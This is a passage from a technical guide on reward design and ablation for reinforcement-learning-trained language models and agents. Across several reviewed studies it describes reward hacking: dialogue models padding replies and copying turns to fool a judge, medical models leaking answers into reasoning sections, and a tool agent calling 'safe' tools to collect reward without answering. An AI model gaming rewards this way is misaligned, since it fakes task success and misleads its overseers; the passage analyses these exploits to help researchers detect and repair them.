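The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method. A larger α makes the true reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it peak sooner. In the best-of-n formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. In the reinforcement learning formula, the corresponding factor is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

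Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploited faulty rewards more, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

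Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The proxy exaggerates progress, but the true reward never falls. A widening gap between the training reward and the held-out measure is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a decline in the held-out measure. A decline suggests that the policy has found answers that the reward model systematically overrates, or that the noise is of some other kind.

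*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It adds that earlier work usually takes the reward model as given and doesn't examine how far a particular set of preference data allows training to go. The formulas can't predict this for a new project until someone measures α and β, but they do give a reason to expect a peak and to save checkpoints on both sides of it.

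### Collecting new preferences as the policy changes

One response to the peak is to collect new preferences on the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their reward models had 70 million, and a model with 7 billion supplied the preferences. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

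The gap between the proxy and the true reward narrowed with each round, though only slightly after the third. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that divergence however the researchers combined the preference data.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Some of that benefit comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model learned from four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, which suggests that comparisons of the current policy's answers help even without more data.

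Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the original supervised model. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it exploited the reward again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A better reward may therefore do little to fix a policy that has already settled on an exploit. Restarting takes more compute and discards any useful learning, but it tests the repaired reward more fairly.

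### How a small evaluation misleads

A held-out measure can raise false alarms or miss real ones if it covers too few questions. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the usual 95 per cent interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50 per cent accuracy on 36 questions, the margin is ±16 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the corresponding margin for the difference between two models tested on separate questions.

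| Questions | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 | ±23.1 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±13.9 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±6.2 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 |

One checkpoint of Verma's search agent scored 66.7 per cent on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 55.6 per cent on 500 questions. The model had not become worse; the first sample was too small to measure its accuracy precisely. If it answered 24 of 36 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first score runs from about 51 to 82 per cent, which includes the second score.

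When the best of several checkpoints is chosen by test score, that score tends to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 55.6 per cent, and each takes a different test of 36 questions. The highest of the ten scores will average about 68 per cent. Giving all ten the same 36 questions reduces this bias, because their scores tend to rise and fall together, but doesn't remove it. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test on a different set of questions.

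Verma now uses 500 questions per dataset to choose checkpoints, and writes that this is enough to detect a difference of 5 points. If each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of 500 questions, the margin of error for the difference is ±6.2 points, which is too large. The same number can be enough when both checkpoints answer the same questions and are compared question by question. For example, if exactly one of the two is right on 60 of the questions, and both are right or both wrong on the rest, the margin shrinks to about ±3 points.

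### A judge that passed its checks and still failed

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A language model of the same size scored each prediction against the person's actual reply. One reward term measured how similar the two were in meaning, and the other measured how much of the reply's information the prediction included. Each term ranged from 0 to 1.

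The small judge had passed a reasonable test before training. The researchers first compared scores from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, with human ratings of 50 samples. They dropped two possible reward terms, for intention and style, because Claude's correlations with the human ratings were only 0.34 and 0.35. For the two terms they kept, those correlations were above 0.5. The small judge's correlations with Claude, measured on 100 samples, were also above 0.5.

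The reward then rose to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that replied directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Over the same training, the average log-probability of the real human replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4 for the first model and −10.2 for the second. This fall isn't conclusive by itself, because a model that always gave one excellent reply would also assign low probability to other good ones. The human evaluation is more convincing, because people choosing between a model's reply and the real one preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5 per cent of the time but never preferred a reply from either judge-trained model.

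Gandhi and colleagues found that the models exploited the reward by writing very long replies, repeating details from the conversation, asking needless questions, copying recent turns word for word, and using parentheses to offer several possible replies at once. Offering several replies can directly raise the completeness term, since one of them may contain the missing information.

The researchers filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward term for length, but these changes led to new exploits. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Cost and rate limits kept the researchers from training against it, so the result supports using a stronger judge for rescoring but doesn't show how well that judge would resist exploitation if used in training. The earlier correlations had the same limitation because they were measured on ordinary replies, not on replies from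 a model trained to score well with the judge.

Changing the objective worked. Supervised training on the real replies raised the win rate to 47.25 per cent. A method that rewarded the model's reasoning for making the real reply more probable reached 49.75 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that would mean people had no preference. With 100 conversations per model, that difference could easily be chance, but both methods did far better than the models trained on the judge's scores.

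### Penalties for known exploits

Adding a penalty is the most direct repair when an exploit is easy to describe. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, applied this to multiple-choice medical questions. Their models had to reason inside a marked section and then give an answer. Some models put the answer in the reasoning section without any real reasoning, and others wrote their reasoning before the section began. The new reward was

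R = 1.0·correct − 0.5·leak − 0.3·structure

The correctness term is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. For the leak penalty, a small language model compares the reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score passes a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

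Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from a medical exam and tested them on 200 questions from the same exam and 200 from a broader health benchmark. The table compares versions trained with and without the penalties.

| Model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exam | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
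| Qwen, health | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, exam | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, health | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |

The drop in Qwen's violations is too large to be sampling error. Llama's results are mixed, and the model broke the rules on only 3 per cent of exam questions before any fine-tuning. None of the differences in accuracy is clear with 200 questions per test.

The larger problem is that the violation rate is measured with the same kind of phrase matching and word counts as the penalties. A model could lower it by reasoning properly, but also by leaking the answer in words that don't resemble the listed phrases. People did prefer the penalised Llama's responses in a small study, but the alternative was Llama before any fine-tuning, so the preference may be due to the other training rather than the penalties. A stronger test would be to have people look for empty reasoning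 without knowing which reward each model had received.

The size of a penalty also limits what it can prevent. A leak with a similarity of 0.8 lowers the reward by 0.4, so a correct answer that leaks still receives 0.6. If skipping the reasoning raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points, the penalty would not discourage it. A larger penalty would take away more reward whenever the phrase matcher wrongly flagged sound reasoning, as with the tutor's leak detector.

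### Learning a correction from comparisons

A hand-written penalty requires someone to describe the exploit. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead learns a correction, g, to the original proxy from comparisons between rollouts. The designer supplies a reference policy, which can be a simple set of rules or an older system. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, pairs its rollouts with rollouts from the reference policy, and collects a judgment of which rollout in each pair is better. It then refits g to all the comparisons collected so far.

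Suppose the proxy gives 10 to a car that blocks the ramp and 6 to a mediocre driver from the reference policy, and people prefer the driver. The correction could lower the first score by more than 4 or raise the second by more than 4. Either would match the preference, but the second would reward the mediocre driver's mistakes. To favour the first, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues minimise

preference loss + λ1·L⁺ + λ2·L⁻

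The preference loss is the standard one for training reward models. L⁺ penalizes any correction to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, L⁻ penalizes changes to the better rollout's score, so the correction falls mainly on the worse one. The weights on L⁺ and L⁻ shrink over the rounds, so the method can raise scores later if that is needed to fit the data.

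They tested the method on simulations of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, and on a small grid where an agent has to water tomatoes. In their diabetes task, the proxy reward weighted cost above health, the reverse of the fault that Pan and colleagues had studied. After two corrections, the method outperformed every alternative in three of the four tasks and matched the best one in traffic. By the end, it had matched or outperformed every alternative in all four tasks, and its policies always outperformed the reference policy.

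Both parts of the method contributed. Without L⁺ and L⁻, training was less stable, and the corrected reward sometimes favoured the reference policy's mistakes. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same loss with other ways of choosing comparisons, those methods needed more comparisons in every task except traffic. The reference policy didn't have to be good, because the method used it as a contrast, whereas a KL penalty keeps the learned policy close to it.

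Each result averages only three training runs, and the simulated judges compared complete rollouts. In the diabetes task, a rollout covers 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days of treatment. A real doctor would find rollouts of that length hard to compare without a summary. Longer training on the corrected reward was harmless in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but it eventually made the diabetes policy worse.

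### Choosing a repair

Patching one exploit often exposes another because training moves to the behaviour with the next-highest reward. Suppose the intended reply earns 1.0, while padding earns 1.6, copying earlier turns earns 1.4 and listing several replies earns 1.2. If the designer subtracts 1 for padding, copying earns the most, and if copying is then penalised too, listing does. The designer has to bring every exploit below 1.0, including those that haven't appeared yet. The penalties can also reduce the reward for good behaviour. If the padding penalty takes 0.3 from a good but long reply, that reply earns only 0.7, so more exploits beat it.

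Before adding a patch, it is worth checking whether the fault lies in the terms themselves or in how the formula combines them.

| What the records show | Likely fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary terms rise while the main term falls | The agent can earn them without doing the task | Gate them behind the main term |
| The held-out measure peaks, then falls as one term keeps rising | The term is useful only up to a point | Cap it near its level at the peak |
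| Transcripts repeatedly contain a fault that no term covers | A missing term | Add a term, and measure the fault in another way |
| The main term rises, but people and outside judges see no improvement | A faulty main score | Improve the judge, or collect preferences on current rollouts |
| The held-out measure falls and nobody knows why | Unknown | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |

A single fix can address several exploits if they share a cause. A gate can stop multiple exploits of the secondary terms, but it would not have stopped the exploits in simulated dialogue, because the main score was unreliable.

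Stopping training early is the easiest option, and it works even when the cause is unknown. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping sooner, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Neither raised the peak true reward, so a team that needs a better result than the best checkpoint still has to repair the reward.

One bad evaluation isn't enough reason to stop a run. The highest score so far is partly luck, so the next one will often be lower even if the policy hasn't changed. A safer rule is to pause after several lower scores in a row, read transcripts from before and after the apparent peak, and retest both checkpoints on a larger set of new questions. If the decline is real, the next run should start from a checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared.

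## Removing terms one at a time: how to run the experiment

Repairing a reward is easier when the designer knows what each term contributes. The direct way to find out is an ablation, in which the designer trains again with one term removed and everything else unchanged, then compares the results. Deciding what "unchanged" means takes some care, and training runs vary so much by chance that a single comparison can mislead.

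### Four designs

The most common design leaves out one term at a time, which tests whether the full reward needs that term. Training on one term alone tests whether that term is enough, as in Tyagi and colleagues' experiments with speech models. A designer can also start with one term and add the others in a chosen order, or train on every combination of terms.

| Design | Question | Rewards to train, n terms | 5 terms | 10 terms |
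|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | Does the full reward need this term? | n + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| One alone | Is this term enough? | n + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Add one at a time | What does each term add to those before it? | n | 5 | 10 |
| All combinations | How does a term's effect depend on the others? | 2ⁿ − 1 | 31 | 1,023 |

Testing every combination of five terms takes 155 runs if the designer trains each of the 31 versions five times. This count includes the full reward but not the version with no terms, because the untrained model serves as that version.

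### The booking assistant, term by term

The booking assistant's reward is small enough to work through by hand. The table gives each behaviour's total under seven versions of the reward, with the original weights.

| Reward | A: books properly | B: long pleasantries | C: ends the call | D: books curtly | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | A |
| Without success | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.15 | C |
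| Without the turn penalty | 1.35 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.05 | B |
| Without courtesy | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.80 | D |
| Success alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | A, B and D tie |
| Turn penalty alone | −0.30 | −1.00 | −0.05 | −0.20 | C |
| Courtesy alone | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | B |

Removing each term causes a different failure. Without the success term, the assistant politely hangs up. Without the turn penalty, it spends twenty turns on a booking that needs six, and without the courtesy term, it is rude. At these weights, all three terms are necessary. Success alone comes closest to being enough, because it rules out hanging up, but it gives the assistant no reason to prefer a proper booking to a rude or long-winded one.

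The table assumes that training always finds the behaviour with the highest total reward, but it may not if the assistant rarely completes a booking at first.

### Averaging over orders

When a designer adds terms one at a time, the change in score from each term depends on the order. Suppose callers rate the service out of 100, giving 90 to A, 60 to B and D, and 0 to C. The untrained assistant scores 30. An assistant trained on success alone mixes A, B and D equally and scores 70. The next table shows how much the score changes when the designer adds each term.

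| Order of addition | Success | Turn penalty | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, turns, courtesy | +40 | −10 | +30 |
| Success, courtesy, turns | +40 | +30 | −10 |
| Turns, success, courtesy | +60 | −30 | +30 |
| Turns, courtesy, success | +90 | −30 | 0 |
| Courtesy, success, turns | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Courtesy, turns, success | +90 | −60 | +30 |
| **Average** | **+53.3** | **−11.7** | **+18.3** |

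The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. They add up to 60, the improvement from 30 to 90. The losses from leaving out one term are 90 for success, 30 for the turn penalty and 30 for courtesy, which add up to 150 rather than 60.

The turn penalty has a negative Shapley value, but removing it from the full reward lowers the score by 30 points. The Shapley value is an average that includes combinations nobody would use, such as the turn penalty alone, which teaches the assistant to hang up. A designer deciding whether to delete the penalty should therefore use the leave-one-out result. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit for the whole improvement among the terms.

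They also take a lot of compute. Ten terms have 3,628,800 possible orders, and although these share combinations, an exact calculation still requires training on 1,023 different rewards. Sampling twenty orders at random reduces this to at most 181, since every order ends with the same full reward. The estimates will be noisy because each effect is a difference between separate training runs.

### Rescaling and retuning

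Removing a term can change the scale of the reward. If five terms range from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of 0.2, deleting one lowers the maximum reward from 1 to 0.8. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the change in scale. In an algorithm without this step, a KL penalty of fixed strength would count for 25 per cent more relative to the reward. The policy might then improve less simply because the penalty held it closer to its starting point. Raising the other four weights to 0.25 avoids this and keeps their ratios the same.

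Normalising each term separately has a similar effect automatically. With five uncorrelated terms of equal weight, each accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in the advantage. Removing one term raises the share of each of the other four to 25 per cent.

An ablation with fixed weights shows what happens if someone deletes a term and changes nothing else. Finding out how good a reward can be without that term requires retuning the remaining weights, which can change the result. For example, in the booking reward without the success term, lowering the turn penalty from 0.05 to 0.015 gives A 0.26, C 0.235, B 0.20 and D −0.01. A, the proper booking, now scores highest even though no term rewards booking.

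That result is fragile, because a fifth behaviour, six turns of charming conversation with a courtesy score of 0.9 and no booking, would earn 0.36. A designer who retunes should therefore look for new exploits before concluding that a term is unnecessary.

Fixed settings introduce a different bias. A learning rate and weights tuned for the full reward may suit it better than any reduced version. It is fairer to give every version the same small tuning budget, much as Moskovitz and colleagues did when they compared fixed weights with constraints. The final test should use new questions, as it should when choosing a checkpoint.

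### What to measure

The versions can't be compared by training reward, because each is trained on a different one. Without the turn penalty, the booking assistant earns 1.50 for a worse call than the one that earned it 1.05 under the full reward. Scoring every version with the full reward largely decides the result in advance, because A has the highest full reward of the four behaviours and any version that learns another behaviour must score lower.

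The main comparison should use a held-out measure of the intended result. The designer should also keep logging the removed term, with a weight of zero, to see whether the behaviour it was meant to prevent has returned. In the version without a turn penalty, this log would show calls growing from six turns to twenty. The designer still needs to read transcripts, because removing a term can cause a failure that none of the original terms measures.

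### How many training runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained an algorithm ten times on a simulated robot, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a run's chance choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the learning curves looked like the results of two different methods.

If each version has k runs, and final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the 95 per cent margin of error for a difference between two versions is

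t · s · √(2/k)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for having to estimate s from so few runs. The table gives the margin when s is 2 points.

| Runs per version | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±8.6 |
| 3 | ±4.5 |
| 5 | ±2.9 |
| 10 | ±1.9 |

With one run per version, the experiment can't estimate s. Testing a trained model on more questions doesn't help, because it makes that run's score more precise but doesn't show how another run would score.

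Testing more terms raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of five terms has an effect, and the designer tests each removal at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent when the tests are independent. Every comparison uses the full reward, so it makes sense to give that version extra runs. Ten runs of the full reward and four of each reduced version add up to 30, the same total as five runs of all six versions, but the standard error of each comparison is about 6 per cent smaller.

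Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages and using the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes a summary less sensitive to one unusual run, but in an ablation that run may be the most important result. If removing a term makes one run in five collapse, the interquartile mean will discard the collapsed run, so the designer should report the number of collapsed runs separately.

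### Two model sizes in place of repeated runs

Repeating an ablation on a second model gives some protection against chance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about images. Their reward had five terms, computed without using the correct answers:

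- **Semantic consistency:** how similar the reasoning is in meaning to the final answer.
- **Word overlap:** how much wording the reasoning shares with the answer.
- **Non-repetition:** how little the reasoning repeats itself.
- **Visual grounding:** how well the things it mentions match regions of the image.
- **Step coherence:** whether each step follows from the one before.

They measured the effect of each removal by average score on six benchmarks, which is properly separate from the reward.

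| Terms removed | Loss, 3B model | Loss, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semantic consistency | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Non-repetition | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Visual grounding | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Step coherence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Word overlap, semantic consistency and non-repetition together | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The five single removals rank in the same order at both model sizes. Two random orderings would match once in 120 times, so the ranking is more believable than one based on either column alone. But the two models share training methods and benchmarks, so a fault in those could affect both.

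Removing the non-repetition term alone hurt performance more than removing it together with the two similarity terms. This may be because the similarity terms reward reasoning that keeps restating the answer, which the non-repetition term discourages. Removing all three would also remove the incentive to repeat. Reading the reasoning from each version would test this explanation. The result shows why a designer who plans to delete several terms should test deleting them together.

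### A tool-using agent on three benchmarks

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained language models to complete tasks with software tools such as calendars, shops and bank accounts. The tools ran on live simulated services, so a transfer changed an account's balance and could fail for lack of funds. The reward had five terms:

- **Validity (weight 0.5):** whether each call names an available tool, supplies the required arguments and runs without error.
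- **Coverage (0.5):** the share of required steps that the agent completes in a permissible order.
- **Efficiency (0.15):** a penalty for exceeding a budget of calls.
- **Tool names (0.2):** the share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution.
- **Arguments (0.1):** the share of argument values that match the reference, counting only calls that already match a required step.

A 4-billion-parameter model was retrained with each term removed in turn. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls. In τ²-bench, the agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telephone company. T-Eval scores skills such as planning and choosing tools separately.

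| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| All five terms | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without arguments | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| All five, with a flat call budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

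The argument term has the smallest weight, but removing it caused the largest loss of any single removal on τ²-bench, 4.2 points before rounding, and left the model slightly below its untrained score. On BFCL, the same removal raised the score by 1.6 points. Removing the validity term lowered the BFCL score by 5.2 points and raised the τ²-bench score by 2.1. Testing on only one benchmark would have given a misleading picture of either term's effect.

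Abdelaziz and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but they did retrain the same model on data generated by a different language model. This lowered its BFCL score by 6.4 points, and they describe the results as within noise. None of the five removals changed BFCL by that much. Changing the training data isn't the same as changing the seed, so 6.4 points is only a rough guide to the noise, but it suggests that the 1.6-point gain could easily be noise. The 4.2-point loss on τ²-bench is more credible because the change of data moved that score by only 0.4 points.

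They attribute the argument result to the model going back to making calls aggressively. A simple test would be to count its calls with and without the term.

The last row of the table tests the form of the efficiency penalty. Normally, the penalty begins only when the agent exceeds the reference number of calls by more than half, so a task with four reference calls has a budget of six. With a flat budget, the penalty starts at the fifth call. The flat budget did worse than no efficiency term on BFCL and τ²-bench, but better on T-Eval. The problem was where the penalty began, but a designer who compared only the flat penalty with no penalty might have concluded that efficiency terms are harmful.

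This distinction also affects the paper's headline claim that the adaptive budget accounts for a drop of about nine points, summed over the three benchmarks. That drop came from flattening the budget, while deleting the efficiency term lowered the sum by only about six points.

### A robot that skipped the middle of its task

The failures are easier to see in a robot. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDPG*, trained a two-armed robot to pick up an AirPods case, open it, insert both earphones, close the case and put it down. The reward for each short sequence of movements was

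r = progress + stage bonus + terminal reward

A separate model used camera images to estimate which of eight stages the robot had reached and how far it had progressed overall. The progress term was the increase in estimated overall progress. The stage bonus was a fixed amount for reaching a later stage, and the terminal reward depended on whether the whole task succeeded.

| Reward | Opened the case | Inserted the right earphone | Inserted the left earphone | Finished |
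|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 96% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Without progress | 96% | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| Without the stage bonus | 96% | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Terminal reward only | 80% | 72% | 64% | 60% |

Each column gives the share of attempts that completed every stage up to that point. Shi and colleagues describe a different failure for each reduced reward. Without progress, the robot had little guidance within a stage, and small losses built up along the sequence. Without the stage bonus, it had little reason to finish a stage rather than hover near its end. With only the terminal reward, it often skipped the earphones and put the case straight down, because a closed case in the gripper looks much the same before the earphone steps as after them, and the reward no longer distinguished the two.

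The skipping is a clear failure, but the evidence that the other two failures differ from each other is weaker. Their success rates are identical for the first five stages, then differ by only 4 percentage points. All the rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests 25 attempts per version, so the gap is probably one attempt. If so, the full reward succeeded 23 times, compared with 20 without the progress term and 19 without the stage bonus. Chance could easily produce those gaps. The fall to 15 successes with the terminal reward alone is harder to explain by chance in the attempts, though it could still reflect an unlucky training run.

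Shi and colleagues tested the terminal reward alone but never removed it from the full reward. Their results therefore show that it isn't enough by itself, but not whether the robot needs it.

The robot loses progress if it moves backwards, so the progress term is close to the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The term can still change what the robot manages to learn in the available time. A drop in performance after removing such a term is therefore compatible with the theorem.

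### Verma's unfinished set

Verma planned to test both the form of the search agent's reward and each of its terms, but completed only part of this work.

| Change | Progress of the run | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | Stopped near step 600 | Collapsed and made needless tool calls |
| All terms, but no gate | Finished | Survived but did worse |
| Constant gate | Finished | Worst of the changes to the reward's structure |
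| Gate kept, but without the method for keeping outputs varied | Finished | Unsteady, and worse on questions that need several facts |
| Without grounding | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Grounding "appears essential" |
| Without the penalty for tool calls | Paused near step 250 | None |
| Without the penalty for repeated searches | Not started | None |

The list has no run without the penalty for malformed calls. Verma acknowledges these gaps and labels the missing results as pending. The claim about grounding still seems too strong, because running out of memory is a technical failure that doesn't show what the agent would have learned.

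Verma saw needless tool calls in the correctness-only run and concluded that the penalty on calls prevents them. This is plausible, but the run removed four terms at once. The penalty on repeated searches could also have prevented needless calls, or the grounding term could have made searches more purposeful. The run that removed only the call penalty would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Verma paused it too early.

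Verma attributes the collapse to saturation and argues that several different terms are unlikely to saturate together. But the earlier plain sum contained all five terms and still collapsed, so having several terms isn't enough to prevent it.

Like the earlier run that collapsed at step 1,302, the ungated ablation added the terms without a gate, but it reportedly did not collapse. The method for keeping outputs varied, which Verma lists as a separate change, may have helped. The ablation may also have ended before step 1,302, or the difference may be chance. Verma rates the evidence from the ungated ablation as strong, but the opposite results are a good reason to repeat both runs.

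### Small differences between dialogue agents

Dialogue studies often report ablations as differences of a few hundredths of a point. In *Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to question attorneys as a US Supreme Court justice would. The policy chooses a type of question or statement, and a language model writes the words. The policy's reward depends on the attorney's next answer, with weights of 0.2 for relevance to the case's conclusion, 0.7 for new information and 0.1 for brevity.

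A language model trained on legal text scored the agents' utterances from 1 to 5 on four qualities. People rated them on the same scale. The table gives the averages.

| Reward | Language-model judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 4.34 | 4.37 |
| Without relevance | 4.28 | 4.17 |
| Without new information | 4.29 | 4.17 |
| Without brevity | 4.31 | 3.92 |

The judge's scores have no error bars. If scores for individual utterances had a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting the difference between 4.34 and 4.29 would take about 1,100 independent scores for each version, and that would still compare only one training run with another. The same language model scored 4.14 without the trained policy, so a difference of 0.05, if real, would be a quarter of the improvement from 4.14 to 4.34.

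Of the three terms, brevity has the smallest effect on the judge's scores but the largest on the human scores. For three of the four qualities, every human average is a whole number divided by 19, after rounding, which suggests about 19 ratings per version. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, two versions need to differ by about 0.45 points on a quality for the difference to stand out from chance. The human scores give some reason to keep the brevity term but are too imprecise to rank the three terms reliably.

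Lin and colleagues also compare the versions by cumulative reward, and the full model scores highest. This is little evidence for keeping any particular term. If each version is scored on its own reward, deleting the relevance term removes up to one point per turn whatever the agent does. If all versions are scored on the full reward, the full model has an advantage because it is the only one trained on that reward.

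For an insurance agent, the main problem is the choice of measure. *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trained such an agent to persuade customers in conversations about motor insurance. A policy chooses which of four expert models to consult about the customer's intent and mood, the key terms and the best approach, and a language model then writes the reply. The policy's reward combines terms for strategy, intent, relevance and variety with a judge's opinion.

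Several of the reported scores measure overlap with a reference reply. BLEU-2, for example, counts shared words and word pairs. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the full system scored 0.398, compared with 0.339 after supervised training alone. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no training on these conversations scored 0.126, and GPT-5 scored 0.036. But a language-model judge rated the 70-billion-parameter model higher than the full system, 4.16 to 3.95. The overlap scores mostly measure how closely a model has learned the dataset's wording.

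People rated the full system 4.36 out of 5 for persuasiveness and the supervised version 2.46. This is much better evidence that the system as a whole helps, but it doesn't show which reward terms were responsible. The main ablation removes expert models, not reward terms, and again uses automatic text measures. For example, removing the expert on persuasion strategy lowered BLEU-2 from 0.375 to 0.284 in a system built on a Qwen model. To learn what a reward term contributes, a study would have to retrain the policy without that term and ask people to compare the two policies' replies.

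## What an ablation does and does not show

An ablation shows how the result changes when one term is removed from a particular reward throughout training, for a particular starting model. Even with enough runs and a good held-out measure, the change may be different if the other terms or the starting model are different, or if the term is removed for only part of training. Treating the size of the change as the amount the model learned from that term is therefore risky.

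### Terms that work only together

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, to answer questions by chaining software tools. To find Mexican restaurants nearby that are open now, for example, the model has to look up the user's location, search there, filter by cuisine, get the current time and filter again. The reward had four terms:

- **Format (1 point):** the software can read the list of calls.
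- **Schema (up to 3 points):** the tools exist, and the calls use the right parameter names and data types. Each mistake in a parameter costs a quarter of a point, and an invented tool loses all three points.
- **Execution (1 point):** every call runs without an error.
- **Answer (5 points):** the final result is correct.

A format failure sets the whole reward to zero. No term compares the calls with a reference solution, so the agent earns the same reward whether it filters restaurants first by cuisine or first by rating. ToolRL, an earlier reward, does make this comparison. An agent trained on it answered 67.49 per cent of test questions, but none that needed five or six steps.

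The ablation kept the format and answer terms in every version and rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. The test set, part of the DepthBench benchmark, had 766 questions about tools that were not in the training data. The table gives accuracy by the number of steps needed.

| Reward | Overall | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.15% | 94.38% | 1.25% | 3.33% | 0% | 0% |
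| Plus execution | 63.58% | 87.29% | 12.63% | 6.67% | 2.22% | 0% |
| Plus schema | 71.28% | 95.21% | 14.74% | 20.00% | 22.22% | 0% |
| All four terms | 98.57% | 99.38% | 97.89% | 100% | 93.33% | 90.00% |

Adding the execution term alone lowered the overall score. Kulkarni and colleagues read the training logs and found that the agent had learned to send most questions to a few "safe" tools that rarely failed. The agent earned the execution reward this way without answering the questions.

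The weights help explain this behavior. If the remaining terms keep their relative sizes, a safe but useless call earns 2 points out of 7. A real attempt earns 7 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, assuming failed attempts crash. A real attempt therefore earns more on average only if it succeeds more than one time in six. Before training, the model succeeded on none of the questions that needed two or more steps.

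Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the schema term lets the reward distinguish good calls from bad ones. However, the term doesn't check whether a tool suits the question, so a safe call to an unsuitable tool still scores 5 points out of 10 under the full reward. A real attempt that crashes because of one wrong parameter name scores 3.75, so attempting scores higher on average than the safe call only if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. The schema term probably helps in a different way, by giving partial credit for nearly correct calls, which can raise the success rate above that threshold.

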